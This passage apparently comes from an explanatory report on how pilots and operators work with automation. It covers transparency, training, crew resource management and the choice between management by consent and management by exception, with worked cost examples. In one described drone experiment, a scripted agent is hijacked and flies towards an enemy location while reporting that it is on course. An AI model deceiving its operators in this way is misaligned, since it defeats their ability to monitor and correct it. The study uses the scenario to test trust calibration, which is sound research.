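On average, participants cleared 13.74 squares a minute with the voice and 13.25 without messages, an improvement of about 4%. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated each minute of play as a separate observation. Minutes played by the same person tend to be similar, so the result is less certain than it appears. The voice did not change how much work participants felt they were doing. The researchers could not tell whether it improved participants' awareness of the game, because participants left 70% of the awareness questions blank and answered most of the others incorrectly.

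The benefit also depended on the participant's role. In the group whose agent did everything unless the participant took over, messages made no significant difference to performance. Participants mostly left the agent alone whether or not it sent messages. This group's role was the closest to supervising powerful automation, so the average improvement across all four groups is weak evidence that messages would help a supervisor.

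Still, 20 of the 24 participants preferred the voice, and they rated the agent as a better teammate when it spoke. They may also have found it more persuasive. In the group that received advice on strategy, the agent sometimes suggested going for squares that earned more points but left more dangerous ones on the screen. Participants followed 53% of these suggestions when written and 75% when spoken.

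The wording was the same in both cases, so participants had no better reason to agree when they heard the suggestion spoken. The agent made these suggestions only when every square was well away from the centre, so they were not necessarily bad advice. But an operator who accepts spoken suggestions more readily could also accept more mistaken ones.

### Explaining the machine's reasons

Researchers call it agent transparency when a design shows operators what an automated agent intends, why, and what it expects to happen. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency. Transparency tended to improve operators' situation awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload, both when they supervised an agent and when they responded to its proposals. The effects varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra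 information into the main display.

Operators do not always use what a transparent system offers. NASA developed a flight-planning aid that recommends airports to divert to in an emergency. Twelve airline pilots tried two versions of it in a Boeing 737 simulator. One version showed only the recommendations. The other also showed the risk of each option and the factors behind it, let pilots adjust the weight of each factor with sliders, and included an electronic checklist.

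On average, pilots resolved the emergencies no faster with the more transparent version, and their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly. Five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, and two more did so in only one scenario. They had received little training with the aid, and a pilot dealing with a fire may not want to adjust the weight given to the weather. Twelve is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

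An explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong recommendation more convincing. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people worked with an AI system on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The system was about as accurate as the participants. Its recommendations improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

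Average performance can hide this effect. Suppose that a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, which also makes 80 good decisions. But the operator now accepts 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10. If accidents come from accepting wrong recommendations rather than rejecting right ones, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

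Tests of transparency should therefore measure how often people accept wrong recommendations as well as their overall performance. Designers could also focus on explanations that operators can check. For example, a pilot who is told that the planning aid does not factor in where a storm is heading can look that up, but a fluent explanation of why a route saves fuel leaves little to check.

### While the operator decides

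Even a clear and accurate message takes time to act on. Sarter describes an experiment by Daniel McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. When people could choose the time to respond to an interruption, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late. When interrupted immediately, they responded promptly but made more errors in the task they had been doing.

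The machine may keep acting during this delay. With the Agenda Manager, pilots took an average of 34.7 seconds to resolve a goal conflict. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses almost 870 feet in that time. If the conflict begins just above the altitude the pilot intended to hold, the aircraft will descend through that altitude before the pilot corrects the setting. Better feedback might save a few more seconds, but designers still have to decide whether the autopilot should keep descending or level off until the pilot responds.

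## Training operators to work with automation

A pilot who already understands why an aircraft has levelled off can correct it sooner than one who has to work out the reason from the displays. Airlines try to build this understanding through training, which has to correct mistaken ideas about how the automation works, help pilots recall what they know when they need it, and teach them to look for changes they did not expect.

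### Mistaken mental models

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Pilots with a wrong model may give the automation an instruction it will not follow, or may fail to intervene because they expect it to correct a problem.

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots descriptions of events in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and asked them to explain the cause. They analysed 178 questionnaires. All the pilots received the take-off event below, and each of the other events went to half of them. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

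| Event | Cause | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam too sharply to turn in time | 83% |
| Aircraft ignores a new altitude as it starts to level off | The autopilot is already capturing the old altitude and no longer responds to new entries | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn selected just after take-off | The autopilot holds the take-off track up to a certain height | 48% |
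| Aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the aircraft kept its last heading | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude restrictions that the pilot programmed correctly | It could not meet them from its position, height and speed | 21% |

A pilot flying by hand can overshoot the radio beam for the same reason the autopilot does, but nothing in manual flying resembles an autopilot that stops accepting new altitudes. Calculations that the flight management computer does not show caused the two events that pilots found hardest. Mauro and colleagues concluded that pilots understood the automation less well as it became more complex. However, they ranked the complexity themselves, and with only five events, some of the difference could come from how often pilots had encountered each one.

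The captains averaged 10,854 flying hours and the first officers 2,418, but neither the pilots' experience nor the source of their training predicted how well they did. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, which would have lowered their scores. The results still suggest that ordinary airline training and thousands of hours of flying can leave large gaps.

### Inert knowledge and narrow monitoring

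Inert knowledge is knowledge that pilots have learned but cannot recall in flight. It is a common problem with actions they seldom perform. Olson gives the example of programming a holding pattern, a circuit that aircraft fly while waiting.

The three pilots in the Boeing 737-300 simulator study who remembered the autothrottle only when the researchers asked about it may have had the same problem. A written test can miss this problem because the question reminds the pilot of the answer.

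Pilots cannot watch every indication, so checking only what they expect to change saves effort. But if they do not notice that a runway change has deleted altitude restrictions, they will not know to re-enter them.

Automation can also leave pilots knowing too little to form sound expectations. Olson describes a simulator study in which some pilots had a system that loaded air traffic control's digital instructions directly into the autopilot and the flight management computer. These pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude that was above them. When the aircraft climbed, their poor knowledge of their current altitude delayed or misdirected their response. Some tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, wrongly assuming it was faulty.

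Better monitoring is now a goal of airline training. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration on airline training, attributed the inadequate monitoring in a series of accidents partly to poor training and partly to airlines' procedures.

### Teaching the logic and practising failures

Airlines can make automation seem simpler by teaching only the steps of approved procedures. Pilots trained this way can handle the situations those procedures cover, but may not know what to do when something else happens. Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches or misses them. Pilots do not need to know the engineering behind the modes. A pilot who had learned the targets of the altitude capture mode would know that entering a new altitude would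 not stop the climb.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also recommends that airlines teach pilots to anticipate mode changes and understand how each mode affects other systems. It advises pilots to check the mode display after every change they select and again after any distraction, and to consider whether the automation's inputs and outputs look reasonable, because pilots often miss their own data-entry errors. In a sample of reports cited in the circular, 44% of such errors went unnoticed. The circular, which the FAA lists as active, is advisory, but US regulations require airlines to train pilots in the subjects it covers.

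Pilots can follow this advice only if their other duties leave them time. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement occupied one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive a new altitude or change radio frequency, so the airline dropped the requirement.

The circular recommends that practice with failures include faulty sensors, problems that are hard to diagnose and situations with no checklist. Realistic practice may help with inert knowledge because pilots learn to recognise the situation as well as respond to it. If they know in advance which failure is coming, they practise only the response.

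Simulator time is limited and expensive, so airlines have often assumed that pilots would learn the automation's limits on ordinary flights. Olson suggested in 2000 that pilots could practise prepared scenarios on desktop computers at work or at home. This would work well for learning how the modes behave, but pilots at a desk face little of the workload and time pressure that make failures hard to handle in flight.

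### Crew resource management for automation

Airlines developed crew resource management (CRM) after a series of accidents caused largely by poor teamwork. In 1972, for example, an Eastern Airlines crew was so focused on a landing gear light that they did not notice the aircraft gradually descending into the Florida Everglades. CRM teaches crews to share information, question one another and redistribute work when someone is overloaded.

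Early courses focused on personality and leadership style. Pilots did not like them much, and airlines found it hard to tell whether the courses changed anything in the cockpit. Over about two decades, the emphasis shifted to specific behaviours that crews could practise in a simulator and instructors could observe.

Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose extending this training to automation in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. Pilots can already use one CRM technique, "verbalize, verify, monitor", with today's systems. Before changing a mode, a pilot says what the change is meant to do. The other pilot checks that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. At Strasbourg, if the captain had said he was setting a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, the co-pilot would have had a reason to check whether the angle mode was active. The technique works less well when both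 pilots share a mistaken belief.

Other parts of the proposal require machines with new abilities. Shively and colleagues want automation that can assess a pilot's suggestion, explain its own, and accept information that it cannot sense, such as what a pilot knows about the hospitals near each airport during a medical emergency. They also want pilots and automation to have "working agreements" that settle in advance who does what, and under which conditions. They recommend that airlines update their CRM courses, but they did not test the idea. Much of the proposal concerns better design, since training alone cannot enable pilots to discuss options with a computer that lacks that ability.

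### An experiment with thirty teams

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of training. The study came from a different group than the block-collecting game. Sixty people aged 18 to 33 worked in pairs to operate a simulated drone with a third team member. They believed this teammate was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. The script let the researchers control how the "agent" behaved and when it failed.

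The agent piloted the drone, and the participants served as navigator and photographer. The team had to photograph targets on the ground, communicating by text. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot its location and any speed or height limits. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

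All the teams had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions with ten teams each:

- The control version taught the basic task.
- Coordination training also encouraged participants to share information early. In the practice mission, the agent sent or requested missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
- Trust-calibration training warned participants that the agent was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission, it was slow to respond, and a researcher told the participants to send their message again.

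Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. Some were equipment failures, in which the photographer or pilot lost flight data, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, or everyone's screens went dark. In others, the agent kept asking for information it had already received, or applied the wrong speed and height. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the agent fly towards an enemy location while sending messages that it was on course. To overcome a failure, a team had to get a good photograph within a time limit, which ranged from five and a half to ten minutes. The researchers left one failure that combined both types out of their analysis.

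Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with agent failures. Instead, teams with coordination training were more likely than control teams to overcome agent failures (p = .024), and neither kind of training made a significant difference to equipment failures. Calibration training also did not significantly improve performance on agent failures.

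Coordination training also had benefits outside the failures. Teams that received it processed targets more efficiently than the control teams, though not significantly more efficiently than teams with calibration training. They also volunteered more information, relative to how much they requested, than either of the other groups.

The researchers suggested that teams needed more than prompt messages to handle equipment failures. When the photographer could not reach the pilot, for example, the team had to send messages through the navigator, but coordination training had rehearsed only the normal sequence. The experiment did not include an alternative called perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's routine. Earlier research found that it helped all-human teams deal with new conditions.

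After the fifth mission, the teams with calibration training agreed more strongly that they had trusted the pilot than either of the other groups did. The groups' scores on a longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly. Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated. The participants gave these answers just after the mission in which the hijacked agent had deceived them, so some distrust would have been reasonable. Calibrated trust is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not, so a single question about overall trust cannot measure it.

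The experiment also gave participants little opportunity to act on their trust, because only the agent could steer the drone. Operators who can take over or choose another system might benefit more from knowing when to do so. Johnson and colleagues distinguish their agent, which worked as a peer, from automation under supervisory control. The experiment had only ten teams in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

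It's also unclear which part of the coordination training worked. The researchers thought participants had learned to share information early by working with the agent, which did so itself, but the slides also included that instruction.

### How better teams communicated during failures

Researchers used the same drone simulator, again with a person playing the agent, to compare communication in stronger and weaker teams. Twenty-two teams flew ten missions over two days, and the researchers then divided them into high, medium and low performers, based partly on how many failures they overcame. The table shows the average number of messages per minute in the high and low groups.

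| Teams | Type of message | No failure | Equipment failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | Volunteering information | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| High-performing | Requesting information | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Low-performing | Volunteering information | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Low-performing | Requesting information | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Both the stronger and weaker teams communicated more when something failed. The weaker teams responded to agent and equipment failures in much the same way, while the stronger teams communicated considerably more when the agent failed. The stronger teams also made more requests during difficult failures, although the researchers had expected fewer because volunteering information is usually more efficient.

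Some of those requests may have come from the agent, since it was scripted to repeat the same question in one failure. The study also could not show that communication caused the better performance, because teams that understood the task well may have both communicated and performed better. But the performance groups did not differ significantly in their total number of messages, so training people just to talk more would probably not help.

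These two studies give little evidence of how long the effects of training last. The thirty teams completed their training and all five missions in one session of about seven hours, so any lasting effect was observed only within that day. The 22 teams had one to two weeks between sessions. They volunteered less information in their first mission after the break, then recovered, which the researchers attributed to briefly relearning the habit. An airline would need to know what pilots retain after months without a failure.

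### Training and poor design

Training can become an excuse for leaving a design fault in place. Suppose a flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions after a runway change without listing them, and an airline trains its pilots to check them each time. If the training reduces missed checks from 30% to 5% of runway changes, pilots still miss 500 in every 10,000, and the airline has to repeat the training for every new pilot. A computer that listed the restrictions before deleting them would remind every pilot at the moment they needed it.

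Instructors also cannot teach what designers have not foreseen or disclosed. Boeing, for example, left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals. The FAA accepts that airlines cannot train pilots for every failure. It wants pilots to recognise the effects of a failure and intervene, even if they do not know the cause. This works if a general response, such as disconnecting the autopilot, solves the problem. Disconnecting the autopilot would not have stopped MCAS, which acted only when the autopilot was already off.

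Mauro and colleagues reply that better displays may simplify a pilot's work, but designers cannot make the automation itself much simpler because it has to fly the aircraft through complex and changing conditions with little help from the pilot. Even a perfect display would leave the pilot with decisions to make. If it showed that the aircraft would miss an altitude restriction, for example, the pilot would still have to know whether to slow down, extend the speedbrakes or ask the controller for a different altitude.

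General knowledge of how the automation works can also help with failures that nobody has practised. A pilot who knows which sensors a mode uses has reason to suspect one of them when the aircraft responds to a problem that does not seem to exist. Pilots can learn this only if the manufacturer discloses it.

Operators therefore need training even when the design is good, but this does not justify training them instead of making an available design improvement. Olson recommended that designers first minimise the limits on pilots' authority, and that airlines then train pilots to avoid situations where the remaining limits could cause trouble. The same order would make sense for the simulated drone. The agent shared information early only during the coordination training and went back to its slower script for the missions. A designer who could build an agent that shares information early would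 have little reason to switch that behaviour off after training, and teams that always worked with such an agent might not need the training.

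## Consent, exception or full automation

Even a well-trained pilot with good displays needs time to respond, so designers usually decide in advance whether the machine will wait for the pilot or continue in the meantime. This rule is called an automation management strategy.

The three main strategies are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the operator does not respond. Under management by consent, the machine does nothing until the operator approves. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Under full automation, the lack of a response has no effect, because the machine neither asks for approval nor offers a veto.

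### One instruction, three strategies

Suppose an air traffic controller sends a digital instruction to descend to 12,000 feet, and the aircraft's computer can load it into the autopilot. Under management by consent, the computer displays the new altitude and the aircraft stays level until a pilot presses a button to accept. Under management by exception, the computer might display the altitude and begin the descent 30 seconds later unless a pilot cancels it, or begin at once and let the pilots override it. Under full automation, the aircraft descends as soon as the instruction arrives. The pilots could still switch off the autopilot, but they would also lose the other functions it was performing.

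Now suppose both pilots are busy and miss the message. With consent, the aircraft stays at an altitude that the controller may need for someone else. With the other two strategies, it descends on time, which is better if the instruction was correct and worse if the controller sent it to the wrong aircraft.

Airliners use all three strategies. The flight management computer does not follow a new route until a pilot activates it. When a pilot selects too steep a climb, the automation may change mode to protect the speed without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can then select something else. A yaw damper counters a swept-wing jet's tendency to swing its nose from side to side. Pilots can turn it off, but while it is on it corrects the motion without involving them, and they would not want to approve each correction.

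Full automation is riskier when a single action has large consequences. Some propeller aircraft have a system that detects a failed engine and feathers its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. Once armed, the system acts without the pilots, because an engine failure just after take-off leaves them very little time. It can save an aircraft that would otherwise be hard to control, but several accidents happened after such systems shut down engines that were working normally.

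A machine that needs consent can still have a lot of autonomy. A pilot may approve a route once and let the computer follow it for ten hours. A yaw damper never needs approval, but it does only one small job. The strategy also doesn't determine what the operator sees. A screen could show an identical "Descend to 12,000" message under consent, exception or full automation.

Using more than one strategy in the same cockpit creates a risk, because the strategy can work like a mode. If pilots believe the computer is waiting for approval when it is actually counting down to act without it, they can make a mode error by doing nothing. The designer therefore has to show which strategy applies to each proposal.

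The value of approval also depends on how well the proposal describes what the automation will do. A pilot who activates a runway change on a Boeing 757 consents to the new runway but may not know that the change also deletes altitude restrictions. This is formally management by consent, but the deletion works more like full automation.

### Where the strategies fall on the levels of automation

Engineers often describe such choices using a list of levels that began in research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of a vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. The table below follows a later version of Sheridan's list, reproduced in *To Intervene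 or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), and adds the matching strategies.

| Level | What the machine does | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None, since the operator does the task |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them or a single suggestion | None, since the operator still has to act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | Exception |
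| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Exception if the operator can override it, otherwise full automation |
| 8–9 | Acts, then informs the operator only on request or when its own rules call for it | Usually full automation |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Full automation |

Consent is level 5 and exception is level 6, and a designer could move from one to the other by changing only what happens when a timer runs out. Yet this move changes who has to act more than any other step on the list. If the operator is inattentive, the work is held up at level 5 and below, but proceeds unchecked from level 6 upward.

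Level 7 is ambiguous because it specifies when the operator is told about an action but not whether the operator can reverse it. The Flight Safety Foundation places automation designed for pilots at this level, where the system "executes the suggestion automatically, then necessarily informs the human". That description covers both an autopilot that changes mode and a flight control system that prevents the pilot from exceeding a speed limit. The pilot can undo the mode change but may be unable to override the speed limit.

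A single level of automation also cannot describe a whole aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation contrasts the Boeing 727, whose pilots worked out almost every navigation and performance figure themselves, with the much more automated 787. A modern flight management computer may calculate an entire descent without help, yet still need a pilot's approval before the aircraft flies it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with part of this problem by dividing a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The three management strategies mainly concern the step from choosing an action to carrying it out. For example, a weather aid could automatically gather and analyse data and recommend a new route, but leave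 the pilot to approve any turn.

Regulators have also moved towards describing automation one task at a time. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four categories of automation and requires any discussion of them to specify which tasks the machine does and to what extent. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

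### The exception principle

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to writers on factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, recommended in 1911 that managers receive only short summaries of the work they supervised. An assistant would first go through the summaries and mark anything unusually good or bad, leaving the manager free to think about broader policy. In the 1970s, engineers working on supervisory control gave the assistant's job to a computer.

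Taylor's principle was about which information to report, whereas the cockpit strategy is about when the machine has permission to act. The two often go together, but they do not have to. A machine could report every planned action and still go ahead unless someone objected. It could also leave routine work unreported and wait for approval when something unusual came up. So a designer who wants to spare operators unnecessary messages does not have to let the machine go ahead whenever no one objects.

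Operators also need to know what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish it from an anomaly, which is any departure from the process's normal behaviour. An exception is a judgement that the person or machine handling the anomaly may not be coping. On the China Airlines 747, the loss of power from an engine was an anomaly. The exception came later, as the autopilot neared the limit of its ability to compensate while still keeping the wings level.

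A computer can detect many anomalies by checking whether a measurement has crossed a threshold, but judging how well another system is coping is much harder. If designers set the threshold low, operators get alerts before they need to step in, and if they set it high, the alert may arrive when the situation is already hard to recover from. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine continually report how much difficulty it is having, like Norman's imagined first officer.

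A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants described supervisors who could see little of what the automatic control was doing and did not know how their own actions would interact with its corrections, so they often left problems to grow. Under management by exception, their hesitation had the same effect as agreement.

### Why the choice has had less study

In 1998 Olson and Sarter observed that most attempts to improve how people and automation work together had focused on feedback and training, and that forms of coordination, such as the choice between consent and exception, had received much less attention.

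*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing control between a person and a computer in a laboratory task. It treated the intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, and many similar experiments followed. But moving from one level to another in an experiment often changes both how much of the task the machine does and whether it needs permission. Little research had examined what happens when the machine's task stays the same and only the meaning of the operator's silence changes, especially among professionals.

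Dekker and Woods point out that researchers have less influence over a design the longer they wait, but early in the design there is no system to test. They faced this problem with plans to let aircraft choose their own routes, leaving air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions.

The researchers' solution was to write "future incidents", such as an aircraft losing its radio in the new airspace. They gave experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher mocked-up pages from future handbooks and asked them to solve the incidents together, using maps and still images of a radar screen. The researchers deliberately set no firm time limit, so the participants could explore as many solutions as they liked. The exercise let the researchers find weaknesses in the plan early, but it could not measure how often a controller would respond in time.

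The remaining reasons are inferences from how aircraft are designed and operated. An airline can change its training every year and a manufacturer can add a message to a display, but changing whether an autopilot waits for approval may affect its software, its controls, the crew's procedures and the safety case the regulator accepted. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to settle the strategy early, and an airline cannot easily switch strategies on aircraft in service to compare how well pilots handle each.

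The effect of a strategy is also hard to separate from the effects of the display and the task. To obtain consent, a machine has to show the operator what it is about to do. If pilots perform better with this machine than with one that acts silently, the improvement could come from having to approve the action or just from being told about it. A fair comparison would give both groups the same message at the same time. Designers also tend to use consent for actions they consider important and full automation for routine ones, so comparing strategies across existing equipment also compares different kinds of work.

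A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of one rule, but doing so may remove the interruptions and competing tasks that determine whether anyone responds. Jamieson and Skraaning raised a similar objection to artificial experiments on levels of automation.

### What airline pilots preferred

Olson and Sarter first surveyed pilots, asking them to rank five implementations of the strategies in 15 flight scenarios and about their experiences with the automation they already used. The results they published in 2000 came from 206 airline pilots.

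The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. This fits the captain's legal responsibility for the flight. A pilot who has to approve an action at least has the chance to refuse it.

Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, when they had a lot to do, or when the task was less critical. A pilot who wants to approve a change of route may be happy to let the aircraft change a radio frequency unless told not to. The shift under time pressure is harder to judge, because there may also be less time to recover from a mistake.

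In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots, or about 161 people, said that automation had surprised them at some point. This figure is a poor guide to how often surprises happen, since a pilot surprised once in twenty years counts the same as one surprised every month. But most of these pilots had had at least one unwelcome experience with automation when they stated their preference.

Many also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. The complaints are compatible because a pilot may disconnect an autopilot by accident if it takes only light pressure on the control wheel, but may be unable to stop it when it matters if it takes a hard push. Airbus had to choose how much force to require when it modified the A300's autopilot.

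Management by exception depends heavily on pilots having a quick and reliable way to stop the machine, and they must be able to find that control before the time runs out. Under management by consent, pilots who do not understand a proposal can leave it alone, and the machine will not act.

According to Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), their earlier survey also suggested that pilots and automation conflict over both goals and implementation. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the goal is acceptable, but the automation does more than the pilot expects, does less, or goes about it in a way the pilot doesn't want. A proposal that displays only the new altitude could help a pilot catch a goal conflict, but to catch an implementation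 conflict, the pilot would also need to see how the aircraft was going to get there.

### Preference and performance

Pilots know things about their work that a designer may overlook, so their preferences are useful evidence about what they will accept and why. But those preferences do not show which strategy leads to fewer errors. People who preferred realistic displays performed worse with them, and pilots who prefer automation that asks for their consent could likewise perform worse with it.

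A person can be in control of a decision without being able to judge it. Pressing "accept" feels like control even if the pilot has misread the proposal. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who had the authority to reject the automation's proposals often failed to detect conflicts in them, and so could not make informed decisions. They did especially badly when the automation was going to do more than they expected.

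Pilots answering a questionnaire also read how critical the task is and how high the workload is, and can then consider which strategy they would want. In flight, they have to judge how critical the task is while handling the workload. Olson cites a review of decision-making which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. Pilots answering a questionnaire may therefore overestimate how carefully they would check a proposal in flight.

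They may be equally wrong about exception. It matters most when the machine makes a mistake while the pilot is too busy to look, but someone who prefers exception under high workload might be picturing the machine handling a routine task correctly and without fuss.

### What an unanswered proposal costs

A simple calculation can show when consent should do better than exception. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from Olson and Sarter's research. Suppose a machine proposes an action and the operator has a limited time to respond. Five quantities matter:

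- *q* is the chance that the operator reviews the proposal in time.
- *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that an operator who reviews a wrong proposal notices the problem.
- *E* is the cost of carrying out a wrong action.
- *D* is the cost of the delay if nothing happens in time.

Under consent, an unanswered proposal causes a delay, which contributes (1 − *q*)*D* to the average cost. If the operator does respond, the only remaining cost comes from wrong proposals that the operator approves by mistake. The average cost of each proposal is therefore:

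Consent = (1 − *q*)*D* + *qp*(1 − *d*)*E*

Under exception, an unanswered proposal goes ahead, and costs something only if it was wrong. Proposals that the operator does review lead to the same errors as before:

Exception = (1 − *q*)*pE* + *qp*(1 − *d*)*E*

The second part is the same in both, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other, leaving (1 − *q*)(*pE* − *D*). Consent is better only when the average harm from letting an unchecked proposal go ahead, *pE*, is greater than the harm from waiting, *D*.

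For example, let *q* = 0.7, *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.5, *E* = 50 and *D* = 0.4. The average loss from an unchecked proposal is then 0.02 × 50 = 1, compared with 0.4 for a delay, so consent should be better. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong.

| Result per 1,000 proposals | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with no timely response | 300 | 300 |
| Delays | 300 | 0 |
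| Errors among the unanswered proposals | 0 | 6 |
| Errors that the operator reviewed but missed | 7 | 7 |
| Total cost | 470 | 650 |
| Average cost per proposal | 0.47 | 0.65 |

More than half of the errors under exception would also happen under consent, because the operator looked at those proposals and missed the mistake. Full automation would carry out all 20 wrong proposals, for an average loss of 1.00. On these figures a veto is always worth having, but only because the calculation leaves out the demands on the operator's attention. If each message caused a loss of more than 0.35 by distracting the operator from other work, full automation would have a lower average loss than exception.

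With these numbers, an operator working under consent would do slightly better by never answering. A reviewed proposal leads to an average loss of 0.5, since half of the wrong ones get through, whereas an ignored proposal leads to a loss of only 0.4. Consent is worthwhile only if the loss from a delay is greater than the loss from errors that survive a review but less than the loss from errors that would occur without one. Here that means a *D* between 0.5 and 1. With *D* at 0.6, for instance, the average loss would be 0.53 under consent and still 0.65 under exception.

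### How far this explains the pilots' preferences

Two of the pilots' three reasons for favouring exception fit the formula. One is time pressure, which makes waiting more harmful. If *D* rises from 0.4 to 2, the formula gives a cost of 0.95 for consent, while exception stays at 0.65. The other is low criticality, which makes errors less harmful. If *E* falls from 50 to 10 and *D* stays at 0.4, the cost is 0.19 for consent and 0.13 for exception.

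Workload does not fit as easily. A busy pilot is less likely to respond, which lowers *q*, but *q* doesn't affect which strategy is better. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 with the original numbers, the advantage of consent doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. The pilots' preference makes more sense once we include the effort of answering. Under consent, they have to answer every proposal they want the machine to carry out, while under exception they can leave those proposals unanswered. If the effort of each answer counts as a loss of more than about 0.26, exception becomes the better option.

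The calculation also assumes that unanswered proposals are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, which is doubtful in a cockpit. Olson reports that most breakdowns in coordination happen in unfamiliar situations with high workload and time pressure, which are also the situations where pilots are most likely to miss a message. If 5% of the unanswered proposals were wrong instead of 2%, exception would produce 15 errors among them instead of six, and its average cost would rise from 0.65 to 1.10. Pilots who choose exception because they are busy may be choosing it when an unchecked action is most dangerous.

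Other assumptions are easier to relax. Some errors can be undone, which lowers *E* under exception if the operator notices soon enough. Operators sometimes reject good proposals, which adds a loss that the formula leaves out. A delay may be harmless for the first minute and serious after the third, so a single value for *D* is only an average.

The most important assumption is that operators are equally good at noticing errors under both strategies. They might be worse under consent if, after seeing hundreds of correct proposals, they have learned to press "accept" without reading. Under exception, they might miss more errors if a countdown rushes them or if they assume that anything important would require their approval. Suppose they notice 40% of errors under consent and 70% under exception. The expected loss is then 0.54 under consent and 0.51 under exception, so exception becomes the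 better strategy even though *pE* is still greater than *D*.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly simulated descents to see how well they judged proposals that needed their consent, because a survey of preferences cannot supply those two percentages.

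## How consent and exception perform under pressure

### Boeing 757 pilots and the proposals they approved

In Olson and Sarter's experiment, 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. The clearances came by data link, as digital messages that the automation could carry out once the pilot consented. Each descent contained a different conflict, so there were 240 chances to catch one. The pilots often missed the conflict and consented to actions they had good reason to refuse.

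Some were goal conflicts and others were implementation conflicts, the two kinds Olson and Sarter had identified from their survey. The table's examples of the impossible clearance and the deleted restrictions come from Olson's research, and the other examples are invented.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance breaks another rule or limit | Fly at 280 knots where the limit is 250 |
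| Goal: impossible | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | "Descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: less than expected | The automation leaves something out | It loads the new altitude but not the speed that came with it |
| Implementation: more than expected | The automation adds something | It loads the new runway and deletes the altitude restrictions |
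| Implementation: different | The automation uses a method the pilot does not want | It descends at once when the pilot meant to stay high for longer |

Pilots were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts. A pilot can catch a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something already known, such as the aircraft's altitude. Implementation conflicts are harder to catch because they aren't visible in the clearance. The pilot has to predict what the automation will do with the clearance and compare that with what the flight needs.

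Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Suppose a pilot approves a new runway and expects to see its name and a new route on the display. If the automation does less, the name or route is missing from where the pilot looks. If it also changes something else, the name and route both appear as expected, and the extra change is on a page the pilot has no reason to open.

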